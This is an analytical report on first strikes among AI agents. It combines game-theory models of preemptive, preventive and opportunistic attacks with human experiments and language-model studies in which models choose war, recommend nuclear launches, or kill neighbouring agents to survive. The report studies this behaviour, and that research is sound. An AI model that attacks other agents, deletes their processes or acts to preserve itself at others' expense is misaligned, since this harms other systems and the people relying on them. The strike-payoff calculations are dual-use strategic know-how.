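# Reputation and sanctions as deterrents to first strikes among AI agents

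## What a first strike is and why an agent would make one

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending messages, running code, spending money or changing files. These agents now deal with one another as well as with people. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) describes Moltbook, an internet forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents to trade information and advice, although some of the posters turned out to be people posing as agents. Agents that share a resource or compete for one can often damage each other, for example by deleting data or shutting down a process. An agent that can do this has to choose whether to attack another agent that has done nothing to it yet. The prospect of a bad reputation and the sanctions that follow might deter it, but how well they work depends on why it would attack.

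In this report, a first strike is an attack on an agent that has not attacked, whatever the motive. Nuclear strategists use the phrase more narrowly. A study of nuclear stability by RAND, a US research organisation, reserved it for a large-scale attack on the opponent's homeland. Among software agents, wiping a database is enough to count. Suppose agents A and B work for different firms on one shared server, and each has permission to stop the other's processes. If A stops B's job while B is only doing its own work, A has made a first strike.

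A preemptive strike is a first strike that the attacker makes because it expects to be attacked soon. For example, agent A might read in a server's log that agent B has scheduled a command to erase A's files at midnight, and revoke B's access an hour before. The US Defense Department's definition requires "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of American policy on attacking before an enemy does, quotes this definition and calls such wording too narrow for most analysis, because the same logic applies when the enemy's attack is only likely. The broader definition also suits AI agents better, because they will rarely be certain that an attack is coming.

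A preventive strike aims at a rival that the attacker expects to grow stronger. For example, if agent B can't harm agent A today but will get administrator rights from its owner next month, A might corrupt B's configuration this week. A preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, while a preemptive attacker wants to hit first rather than second. RAND uses Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as its standard example of preemption and Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak as its example of prevention. Clear cases of preemption are very rare in the history of war, and preventive attacks are more common.

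Both kinds of strike come from a fear motive, because the attacker would rather strike than be hit while passive. "Fear" here means an estimate of danger and implies nothing about feelings. RAND distinguishes these strikes from opportunistic aggression, in which the attacker strikes because the victim is vulnerable and there is something to win. If A stops B's job to get B's share of the processor, A acts from a gain motive, and B's intentions play no part in A's decision.

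Researchers have put language models in all of these positions, though only in simulated wars. In one scenario from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the model receives credible intelligence that its opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike, and is told that the side that strikes first will probably survive while the side that hesitates faces annihilation. A first strike there would be almost purely preemptive. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the only motive is gain. The model decides for Alpha, the only one of two fictional nations with nuclear weapons, in the tenth and last round, and a launch destroys Beta and wins the game with no possibility of retaliation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) has an example with mixed motives. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model playing the nation Red, reasoned that its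 rival Purple had acquired nuclear capabilities and that a full nuclear attack would both neutralise the threat and "establish Red's dominance in the region". This combines prevention and gain, as real cases probably often will.

### The payoffs

A simple game separates the motives for a first strike. Two agents choose simultaneously whether to attack or hold back. Each gets 1 if both hold back and 0 if both attack, values that only set the scale. The other payoffs depend on g, the extra gain from attacking an agent that holds back, and l, the loss from being attacked while holding back. The notation comes from *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021), a mathematical study of cooperation among strangers.

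| Payoff to this agent | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| This agent holds back | 1 | −l |
| This agent attacks | 1 + g | 0 |

Clark and colleagues take both g and l to be positive, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With g at 0.5, an agent that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 1.5 instead of 1. Against a neighbour that attacks, it gets 0 by attacking instead of −l. Attacking is the better choice either way, so even an agent that knows its neighbour is peaceful has a reason to attack. Two agents that reason like this both attack and end with 0 each, when they could have had 1 each.

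Now let g be negative, so that an agent loses more than it gains by attacking a peaceful one. Each agent then does best to hold back if the other holds back, but it still does best to attack if the other attacks. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because an agent's only reason to attack is the suspicion that the other will, and it can hold back once it is assured otherwise.

The sign of g depends on what an attack gains and what it uses up. A's raid on B's processor share probably has a positive g, while an attack that uses up A's own budget and gains nothing has a negative g.

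Experimenters have recreated the assurance case in the laboratory with people. In the version of the preemptive strike game used in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), two participants each start with 1,000 yen and have 30 seconds in which either may press a button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, the other loses 500, and a slower press has no effect. If neither presses, both keep everything. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic describes pressing as a way to destroy a potential enemy's power to attack, in a game where staying passive pays best. Pressing earns no money, but a participant might still do it out of spite, to finish ahead of the other. An earlier experiment with the game therefore included a condition in which only one participant had a working button. That participant had nothing to fear, so any attack had to have another motive, and almost no one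 in that position attacked.

### How much fear is enough

In the assurance game, we can calculate how much suspicion justifies an attack. Here k, which equals −g, is the payoff an agent loses by attacking a passive agent instead of leaving it in peace, and p is the agent's estimate of the chance that the other will attack.

An agent that holds back gets 1 with probability 1 − p and −l with probability p. An agent that attacks gets 1 − k with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. Attacking comes out ahead when p × l is greater than (1 − p) × k, which rearranges to

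p > k / (k + l).

The left side of the first inequality is the expected loss from wrongly waiting, and the right side is the expected loss from wrongly attacking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling expresses the same criterion as odds.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let k be 0.2 and l be 3. The threshold is then 0.2 / 3.2, or 6.25 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance of attack, holding back is worth 0.80 and attacking 0.76. At 10 per cent, holding back is worth 0.60 and attacking 0.72. So an agent that is 90 per cent sure its neighbour won't attack, and that would much prefer peace, still does better by attacking. The threshold is low because an agent loses much less by attacking a peaceful neighbour than by being attacked while holding back. If the agent keeps a backup out of its neighbour's reach, so that l falls to 0.2, the threshold rises to 50 per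 cent.

The laboratory game is milder than the invented case. If both participants press and are equally quick, each keeps 700 yen on average, so waiting when the other presses costs 200 yen, and pressing when the other would have waited costs 100. A participant who cares only about money should press only if the chance of the other pressing is above one third.

### How suspicion feeds on suspicion

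So far p has been fixed, but the other agent is making the same calculation. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this turns a small danger into a large one. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think that the burglar thinks so, and each further layer of this reasoning seems to add another reason to fire.

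Schelling gives each player a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident, and assumes that both otherwise reason correctly. Fear of attack then either leaves both players' decisions unchanged or makes both attack, rather than building up gradually as the story suggests. In his main example, where k and l are both 0.5, both players hold back despite a 20 per cent chance of irrational attack on each side, because restraint is still worth 0.64 against 0.40 for attacking and both can see that. If the chance rises to 80 per cent for just one of them, the other has to attack in self-defence, and the first player foresees this and attacks too.

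A gradual spiral needs another cause. One possible cause is fear, since each man's fright makes him more likely to shoot, which frightens the other. The second matters more for software because it requires neither emotion nor faulty reasoning. Suppose each side relies on an imperfect warning system. For a given quality of system, missing fewer real attacks means raising more false alarms, and a false alarm can trigger an attack on an innocent party. When the danger rises, a rational player will usually make its system more sensitive. This makes the player more dangerous to its neighbour, which then has reason to make its own system more sensitive.

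To continue the earlier invented example, suppose each agent starts with a 3 per cent chance of attacking because of a bug or a hostile instruction. Each then makes its alarm more sensitive, which adds a chance of mistaken attack equal to half the danger it sees in the other. The estimates climb from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25 per cent and level off at 6, just under the 6.25 per cent threshold, so neither agent does better by attacking. If the added chance is six tenths of the perceived danger, the estimates go from 3 to 4.8 to 5.88 to 6.53 per cent. That is past the threshold, so both agents do better by attacking, though neither wanted to at the start. Schelling likewise found that the process may settle or explode depending on the parameters. He also noted exceptions in which a rise in danger leads a player to make its system less sensitive.

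Schelling's remedies are odd but follow from the argument. A player can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or by paying for a better warning system for its opponent. Neither remedy depends on anyone's past conduct. They would be hard for AI agents to copy where one agent cannot inspect another's settings. Schelling saw the same problem with agreements about alarm systems.

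### When the agents meet again

All of this concerns a single encounter. In repeated play, the agents meet over many rounds, or each meets a succession of partners, and how an agent acts in one encounter can change how others treat it in later ones. An attack can therefore lead to later losses that the table does not include.

How much this future loss matters to an agent depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts relative to this one. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it comes in the next period and 0.81 if it comes in the period after that. Endless peace that yields 1 per period, starting now, is worth 10 in total. With δ at 0.5, it is worth only 2. An agent's δ may be low because it is impatient or because it may not survive to the next period. In the model of Clark and colleagues, each player survives to the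 next period with a fixed probability, which serves as the discount factor. For a software agent, the equivalent is the chance that it will still be running and still dealing with the same community under the same name. An agent that expects its operator to delete it when the task ends has very few future payoffs to lose.

If agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move, leads them to attack in every round. Nobody can answer an attack after the final round, so both agents attack in it. Both know this one round earlier, so holding back then gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. This matters for *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, which asks its models only about the final round, when a launch can't be punished later. But the result requires g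 to be positive. Schelling applied the same kind of reasoning to an assurance game with moves in turn and found that the players held back at every move as long as the chance of irrational attack stayed low enough.

### The two jobs of reputation

Reputation can affect this decision in two ways. It can lower p, because A has reason to think B is less dangerous if B has shared servers with many agents and never attacked one first. In the example above, a fall in p from 10 per cent to 5 is enough to change the right choice. Reputation can also make attacking B more harmful to A later, because agents that learn of the attack may refuse to deal with A or attack it in turn.

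Which of these helps depends on the motive. Lowering the fear of attack does not remove the gain motive, since an agent with a positive g attacks even a neighbour it trusts completely. A penalty can remove it. If g is 0.5 and attacking a passive agent brings later losses worth 0.7 today, the attacker loses 0.2 on balance. But this is the assurance game again, with k at 0.2, and if l is still 3, a 6.25 per cent suspicion that the neighbour will attack is enough to make the agent attack first. A penalty just large enough to deter attacks for gain will therefore not deter attacks made out of fear. Raising the threshold to about 29 per cent would require later losses worth 1.7. These would have to fall only on agents that attacked a passive neighbour, so someone must be able to establish that the neighbour was passive.

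Penalties of any kind may fail to deter an agent in acute fear. RAND judged that threats of retaliation are unlikely to deter preemption by an enemy that already expects catastrophic losses from an imminent attack, because it has little left to lose. An agent that expects to be deleted within the hour is in much the same position, because a sanction would spoil only later dealings that it doesn't expect to have. Penalties can matter more when the threat is less certain. Israel chose not to strike Egypt preemptively in October 1973, and RAND's explanation is that the political damage abroad would have outweighed a considerable military advantage.

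RAND notes that concern for reputation can also push an agent towards a strike. An agent that benefits when others think it dangerous may have reason to attack even where the table shows none.

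## How often people and language models strike first when no record is kept

Judging how many attacks reputation prevents requires knowing how often agents attack when they have no reputation to lose. Experimenters have studied this by pairing anonymous strangers and telling nobody else how they behaved. Experiments on people have mostly used games in which attackers gain nothing, so only fear or spite can explain an attack, while those on language models have mostly used games in which attackers can gain something. The attack rates for people and models therefore measure different things, even when they are similar.

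### People with nothing to gain by attacking

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, introduced the button game described earlier, with higher stakes than the later version. Each participant started with 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds to decide whether to press. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000. About half of the participants pressed. In a control where only one player in each pair had a button, 1 of 26 pressed it, which suggests that participants in the main game pressed out of fear rather than spite.

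The fear had some basis because many people did attack, but they attacked only because they were afraid too. If two players press equally quickly, each keeps 950 yen on average, while a player who waits and is attacked keeps 500. In the earlier notation, k is 100 yen and l is 450, so pressing pays once the chance of attack is above about 18 per cent. With half the participants pressing, a player could expect 1,175 yen from pressing and 1,000 from waiting.

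Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, ran the same comparison with 140 students in China and got a very different result in the control condition. When both players had a red attack button, 56.5 per cent pressed it. When the other player had no button, 32.4 per cent still did. They may have acted out of spite, or they may have misunderstood the situation. The instructions presented the button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss, which makes little sense against a player who can't cause one. Participants in this condition also rated their worry about an attack at 1.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, although the other player couldn't attack them.

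Liu and colleagues then added a blue button. Pressing it cost each player 10 coins and disabled any further attack. When both players were armed, 46.4 per cent pressed blue and only 13 per cent pressed red, no more than the 16.9 per cent who pressed red against an unarmed player. Most people who acted under threat apparently wanted to disarm the other player, and had little interest in causing a loss when they could cheaply avoid it.

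*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* left out the one-sided control and used a questionnaire to separate fear from spite. Of 176 students, 34 (19.3 per cent) pressed. These attackers reported more worry than the other students that their partner would press first (5.5 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). Participants also rated how satisfied they would be with a successful attack, which left them with 900 yen, and with mutual restraint, which left them with 1,000. A spiteful player should prefer the attack, but only five people did, all of them attackers. Another 17 attackers preferred mutual restraint, and the remaining 12 had no preference.

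The researchers concluded that most of the attacks came from fear. That seems right for the 17 and arguable for the 12. But participants gave all their answers after the game, when those who had attacked may have overstated their worry to justify themselves. Thirty of the 34 attackers were men. Nobody had predicted this gap, and the 2013 experiments found no significant one. Neither study found that participants attacked members of another group significantly more often than members of their own, at least when the experimenters had just created the groups.

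In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had 399 students play alone or in teams of three, against an individual or a team. In each of the four conditions, 50 individuals or teams decided whether to attack. Each team had five minutes in a soundproof cubicle to agree on its decision. The researchers expected both individuals and teams to attack more often when they faced a team, because people tend to expect groups to be more aggressive than individuals.

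The result was close to the opposite. Their test statistics imply that 42 per cent of individuals attacked another individual, 34 per cent of individuals attacked a team, and 44 per cent of teams attacked another team. But 72 per cent of teams attacked a lone individual, even though they had nothing to gain by it. Mifune and colleagues offer two explanations after the fact. The team had more to lose, since a successful attack by the individual would cost it 1,200 yen in total, while a successful attack by the team would cost the individual 400. The team may also have wrongly assumed that anyone facing three opponents would be frightened enough to attack.

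These experiments differed in their stakes and in how much suspicion would justify an attack. The table gives that threshold for a player who cares only about money, assuming that two players who both press are equally quick.

| Experiment | Cost of attacking and loss if attacked | Threshold | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first experiment | 100 and 1,000, from 1,500 yen | 18% | about 50% |
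| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 100 and 400, from 500 yen | 40% | 42% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 100 and 500, from 1,000 yen | 33% | 19% |
| Liu and colleagues, both armed | 10 and 100, from 150 coins | 10% | 57% |

The two games with the lowest thresholds had the highest attack rates, as the theory would suggest. But the middle rows are in the wrong order and the instructions also differed, so stakes can't be the whole explanation. In the 19 per cent case, a player who knew the true rate would have earned about 40 yen more by waiting, so the attackers misjudged the danger or paid for safety. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) describes a group version in which the threat made participants more fearful but didn't change their behaviour.

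Each of these games lasts a single round. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round either player could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost all its earnings, earned far less from then on and could no longer deactivate the attacker. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite, but they did find a strong fear of it. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that up to 80 per cent of players in that game struck, although a strike brought no material gain.

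Players in the 2014 game have a history, because each knows that the other hasn't struck so far. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably, which fits the idea that players lose their reason to attack when they think they are in less danger. But the victim can't hit back and no later partner hears of the strike, so an attacker faces no sanction.

Abbink, Dong and Huang added weapons, which players could buy in the first 12 of 13 rounds. A strike succeeded only if the attacker had more weapons than the victim, and a strike between equally armed players ruined both. Players struck much less often when they couldn't see the other side's stock. They struck far more often when one side began with an advantage, and less often when the two earned their money by trading with each other. None of these effects depends on a reputation with outsiders. Players knew which round was the last, but strikes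 cost money and won nothing, so by backward induction players who care only about money should never strike.

### Language models that gain by attacking

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran the nearest equivalent with language models. In each of 320 games, copies of a single model played against one another. Every round, each agent chose to attack or do nothing, without seeing the others' choices. The game ended after any round with an attack, an outcome Chupilkin calls a war.

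The prompt ranks the outcomes without putting numbers on them. From best to worst, they are attacking a passive agent, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and staying passive under attack. This makes g and l both positive, as in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent may therefore attack out of fear, for gain, or for both reasons, and its choice doesn't reveal which. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, gave both reasons, saying that attacking brings the best outcome if the others are passive and avoids the worst if they aren't. In the human games above, by contrast, attackers always ended up with less than they would have had under peace.

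In the baseline, two agents played for what the prompt called an unknown number of rounds. Chupilkin then changed one thing at a time, by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting them send public messages. In every condition, each model played 20 games, and the program stopped each game after ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war. The figures for single models are calculated from Chupilkin's totals and comparisons.

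| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known ten rounds | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini (Google) | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

In the baseline, 79 of the 160 agents attacked, which happens to match the half of participants who pressed in the original human experiment. But that average combines a model that went to war in 19 of 20 games with one that never did. The choice of model made more difference than any of Chupilkin's changes to the game. The model that never went to war might still do so occasionally, since a model that went to war in one game out of eight would have about a 7 per cent chance of playing 20 games without a war.

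Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first round, before the agents knew anything about each other's conduct. Only one of the 29 games that were peaceful in that round later turned to war. Of the 28 games that stayed peaceful, 20 were Sonnet's, so the lasting peace mostly reflects agents that were inclined to keep it from the start rather than growing trust.

When the agents knew which round was last, all 80 games ended in war. GPT-5 and Gemini wrote out the backward induction described earlier, from the tenth round to the first, and even Sonnet attacked in every game. Agents that followed this reasoning perfectly would both have attacked in round one, but 60 of the wars began there and only one in the final round, and in 28 of them only one agent attacked. The program stopped at ten rounds in every condition, so the agents' knowledge of the end must have caused the difference.

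A third agent would raise the war rate even if no agent became more aggressive, because one attack ends a game and there are more agents that might make it. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49 per cent to 62 per cent, and Sonnet went from no wars to six in 20 games. In 33 of the 65 wars, all three agents attacked in the same round.

The effect of messages is harder to interpret. Chupilkin argues that agents used them to build shared expectations and informal rules. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that an agent wanting to end the peace should announce its attack a round ahead, which would remove the advantage of surprise. But agents could read a message only in the round after it was sent, and 33 of the 34 wars in this condition began in round one. The drop in wars from 52 to 34 therefore came almost entirely before any agent had read a message, so the content of the messages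 can't explain it. Perhaps drafting a public pledge made a model more likely to keep it, or the prospect of talking made peace seem more likely to last. After the first round, one of the 47 surviving games broke down, about the same as without messages.

Chupilkin also sorted the agents' private explanations by their main argument. In the baseline, 50.8 per cent of entries were about sustaining cooperation over an unknown number of rounds, and 27.9 per cent were about precaution or preemption. The usual precautionary argument was that attacking rules out the worst outcome. With three agents, precaution rose to 34.4 per cent. Little can be learned about attackers from these shares, because about 84 per cent of the baseline entries come from games in which nobody attacked. A two-agent game produces only two entries if war starts in round one, but 20 if it stays peaceful. Chupilkin also warns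 against treating the explanations as a view into the model's thinking, because the model writes them on instruction.

The design also can't show how reputation would change the models' behavior, because the game ends with the first attack and no record of aggression can form. It measures how often these models attack when no reputation is at stake. The attacker never deals with its victim or anyone else again, so nobody can avoid it, punish it or warn others about it. It gives up only the remaining peaceful rounds, and the prompt doesn't specify whether payoffs add up from round to round. A model that assumes they do has a reason to hold back that doesn't apply if it assumes a single final result, which may explain some of the differences between models. Chupilkin lists reputation across several interactions among the extensions still to be tried.

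There seems to be no published replication yet with models released in 2026. Two other studies from that year are poor substitutes because nine models each make a single choice after nine scripted rounds of escalation in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, and the crisis from *AI Arms and Influence* described earlier begins with intelligence that an attack is coming. Chupilkin's four models attacked at very different rates, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models attack at rates similar to theirs.

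### Attacks for resources

Other researchers have given language-model agents resources to fight over. Their simulations are based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple programmed agents gather sugar on a grid and die if they run out. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) replaced the programmed rules with language models. Their agents spend energy whether they move or stay put, and can share energy with a neighbour or kill it and take its energy. The prompt describes these rules without giving the agent a goal.

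In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. Staying still used one unit per step, so both would soon die unless one took the other's energy. The researchers ran the test with the standard prompt and again with one added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, standard prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
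|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six per model and prompt. The difference between 50 per cent and zero could therefore be three trials. The rates may also overstate first strikes by including retaliation, because one of the agents they quote said it attacked because the other had already attacked it.

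The two researchers interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent after a single added sentence, and they think this fits their reading because the model attacked less when it took the danger to be part of a game. The drop fits at least as well with a model that continues whatever kind of story the prompt suggests. Five of the eight models never attacked, even with death a few steps away, which is a problem for any general claim about instinct.

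Attacks also seem to be rare where agents have alternatives. *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* (Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, 2026) used a larger Sugarscape in which all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. An attack was a fight to the death that the agent with more sugar nearly always won, and the winner took the loser's sugar. Agents attacked in 4,521 of the 376,419 cases where one stood next to another, or 1.2 per cent. The rate per decision was higher, at roughly 5 to 6 per cent with one agent adjacent, probably because agents already walking somewhere kept going without making a new decision.

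Moroni and colleagues also worked out when an attack would have yielded more than gathering sugar. Agents attacked in 1.41 per cent of those cases and 1.03 per cent of the rest, although they couldn't see how much sugar a neighbour had. Genetic difference explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in attacks, even though agents were told in the prompt that it makes them more aggressive towards each other. Agents mostly responded to others by moving away. They chose to move in 84 per cent of decisions when another agent was in sight and 42 per cent when none was. Players can't move away in the human button games or in Chupilkin's game.

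## When expected future dealings restrain an attacker

In most of the games described so far, an attacker had little to lose in the future, because play stopped or the victim couldn't retaliate. The situation changes if two agents expect to keep meeting, neither knows which meeting will be the last, and the victim of an attack can retaliate later. An attacker then gives up future peace, and if it cares enough about the future, that loss outweighs what it gains from the attack.

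### The standard condition

Suppose agents A and B play the game in every period, and g is always positive. Both hold back until one of them attacks, after which both attack in every period. Game theorists call this a grim trigger.

If A always holds back, it gets 1 in each period, which is worth 1 / (1 − δ) in total. If it attacks now, it gets 1 + g now and 0 in every later period. Holding back is at least as good when 1 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

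δ ≥ g / (1 + g).

With g at 0.5, the threshold for δ is one third. An agent with δ at 0.5 expects 2 from peace and 1.5 from attacking, so it holds back. With δ at 0.25, it expects only 1.33 from peace, so it attacks.

The threat is credible, because an agent that expects an attack does best by attacking too. It is also the harshest threat B can make alone, since A can always secure at least 0 by attacking. So if δ is below one third, no response from B will deter A. Milder responses work only if A is more patient. If the two fight for one period and then return to peace, A holds back only if δ is at least 0.5. With two periods of fighting, the minimum falls to about 0.37. A short punishment may still be better if some attacks are accidents, because under permanent hostility a single software fault would end the peace for good.

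People do take future rounds into account in this game. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which a random rule decided whether play continued, so the chance of another round served as δ. A higher chance significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, in a pattern close to the theory's predictions. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many such experiments and found that cooperation is more likely when an equilibrium can support it.

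Meeting the condition makes restraint more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Permanent mutual attack is an equilibrium at every δ, so two very patient agents can still end up fighting if each expects the other to attack. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a different critical discount factor for players who can talk before they choose their strategies, and finds it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory. The condition also applies only if the agents don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, backward induction removes the threat of retaliation. The language models that knew they had ten rounds went to war in every game.

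### A strike that removes the retaliator

The standard condition assumes that B survives the attack and can retaliate. If B is a software agent, the attack may prevent this by deleting B's process or revoking its credentials. The following extension is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from published work.

Suppose an attack on a passive agent permanently disables it with probability q. If A attacks B and succeeds, A gets w in every later period, where w can exceed 1 because A may take over B's share of the server and keep its own. If the attack fails, the two agents remain hostile permanently and A gets 0 from then on, as before.

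Attacking is now worth 1 + g in the current period plus an expected qw in each later one. Peace is worth 1 in every period. A future payoff of 1 per period, starting next period, is worth δ / (1 − δ) today, so restraint holds when

(1 − qw) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ g.

The left side is what A loses later by attacking, and the right side is what it gains at once. As long as qw is below 1, this rearranges to

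δ ≥ g / (1 + g − qw).

With g at 0.5, q at 0.8 and w at 1, the threshold rises from one third to about 0.71. A successful strike leaves A as well off in later periods as peace would have, so A is worse off later only if B survives and fights on, which has a one in five chance of happening.

If w rises to 1.5, A can expect 1.2 per period after attacking, against 1 under peace. The formula then gives a threshold of 1.67, which no discount factor can reach. A gains now and expects to gain later, so caring more about the future strengthens its reason to attack. Whenever qw is at least 1 and g is positive, no amount of patience will deter A.

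Third parties can change this by making a successful attacker worse off. Suppose they impose a loss of s per period, for example by refusing to trade with A, so that the spoils fall to w − s. A threshold exists again only if 0.8 × (1.5 − s) is below 1, so s must exceed 0.25.

| Case, with g = 0.5 | Expected payoff per later period after attacking | Lowest δ that restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Victim always survives | 0 | 0.33 |
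| q = 0.8, w = 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| q = 0.8, w = 1.5 | 1.20 | none |
| Same, with s = 0.25 | 1.00 | none |
| Same, with s = 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Same, with s = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Same, with s = 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 |

A loss just above 0.25 restrains only extremely patient agents. To bring the threshold back to one third, the third parties would have to take away all the spoils. Punishing failed strikes as well would work slightly better, because the attacker would then face the loss whether or not it succeeded, and any loss above 0.2 would restore a threshold. Why third parties would accept the burden of imposing s is a separate problem.

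B's owner can also try to lower q. When w is 1.5, a threshold exists once q falls below two thirds. A backup that A can't reach might lower q that far if the owner restarts B quickly. The backup helps here by making A's attack less profitable, whereas in the one-shot game it helped by giving B less reason to fear an attack.

### Experiments in which a longer future brings more fighting

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a case in which patience makes attacking more attractive. In their model, two rivals compete for a prize in every period. They pay for arms whether or not they fight, and they can't make a binding agreement to disarm. A fight destroys part of that period's prize and eliminates the loser. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later period and needs no arms. A threat of later punishment is useless here because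 an eliminated player can't carry it out.

In the experiment, 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles played matches against changing partners. The prize was 100 points per round, and each player paid a fee of 30 points that stood for arms. If both chose "split", each netted 20 points per round. If either chose "flip", the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that. Players chose only once per match, before they knew how many rounds it would last.

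The chance of each further round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, the values that Dal Bó had used.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Under the theory, fighting is the better choice when δ is above one third, and the condition in the illustration gives the same answer. If settling counts as 1, the expected 5 points in the first round make g equal to −0.75. With w at 5 and q at 0.5, qw is 2.5. An attack therefore yields less than settling at first but more later, and the condition gives restraint only when δ is at most one third. By coincidence, the standard example has the same threshold, but restraint there needs δ to be at least one third.

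In this design, fighting can be worthwhile only because of the arms fee of 30. Without it, each player would net 50 points per round from settling, and fighting would offer an even chance of 100, which is also worth 50. A fight would then gain nothing in later rounds and destroy 30 points in the first. With the fee, a player that removes its rival also no longer has to arm against it. The effect grows if players choose how much to arm, because patient players arm more heavily and so have more to save. An AI agent that spends much of its budget watching a neighbour could be in a similar position. Even without such costs, qw would be above 1 for an agent that had been sharing a fixed resource equally with its neighbour and attacked by surprise with better than even odds of disabling it.

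The experiment shows that many people understand this incentive. More than half of the participants (39 of 72) fought more often in both of the longer conditions than in the single-round one. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether trust could have prevented the fighting, because players had no way to build it. They couldn't watch how a partner behaved and respond, and a settlement in the first round bound both players for the rest of the match. Fear of a first strike also played no part, since a player had the same chance of winning whoever started the fight.

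The model also assumes that a fight destroys the same amount however heavily the players have armed. Smith and colleagues (2014) question this assumption in *The Costs of Conflict*, arguing that cooperation becomes more likely if heavier arms cause more destruction. The result that patience makes war more likely therefore depends on how much a fight destroys as well as on what happens to the loser.

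### Experiments in which the loser comes back

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, studied conflict with a rival that is about to grow stronger. Each round has two stages, and the players have 10 tokens to divide in each stage. The rising player proposes a division, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight costs each side 5 tokens and decides who wins all 20. The declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second.

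The declining player can expect 11 tokens from fighting at once. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage. It may promise more for the second, but it has no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. The theory therefore predicts war in every round. Students in Nanjing fought in the first stage of 56.6 per cent of rounds when they met a random partner each time.

The rate fell to 37.4 per cent when the same two players stayed together for 20 rounds, and to 28.9 per cent when players met random partners but could exchange messages for two minutes before each round. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Backward induction predicts war in every round even with a fixed partner, so the players were more peaceful than it predicts.

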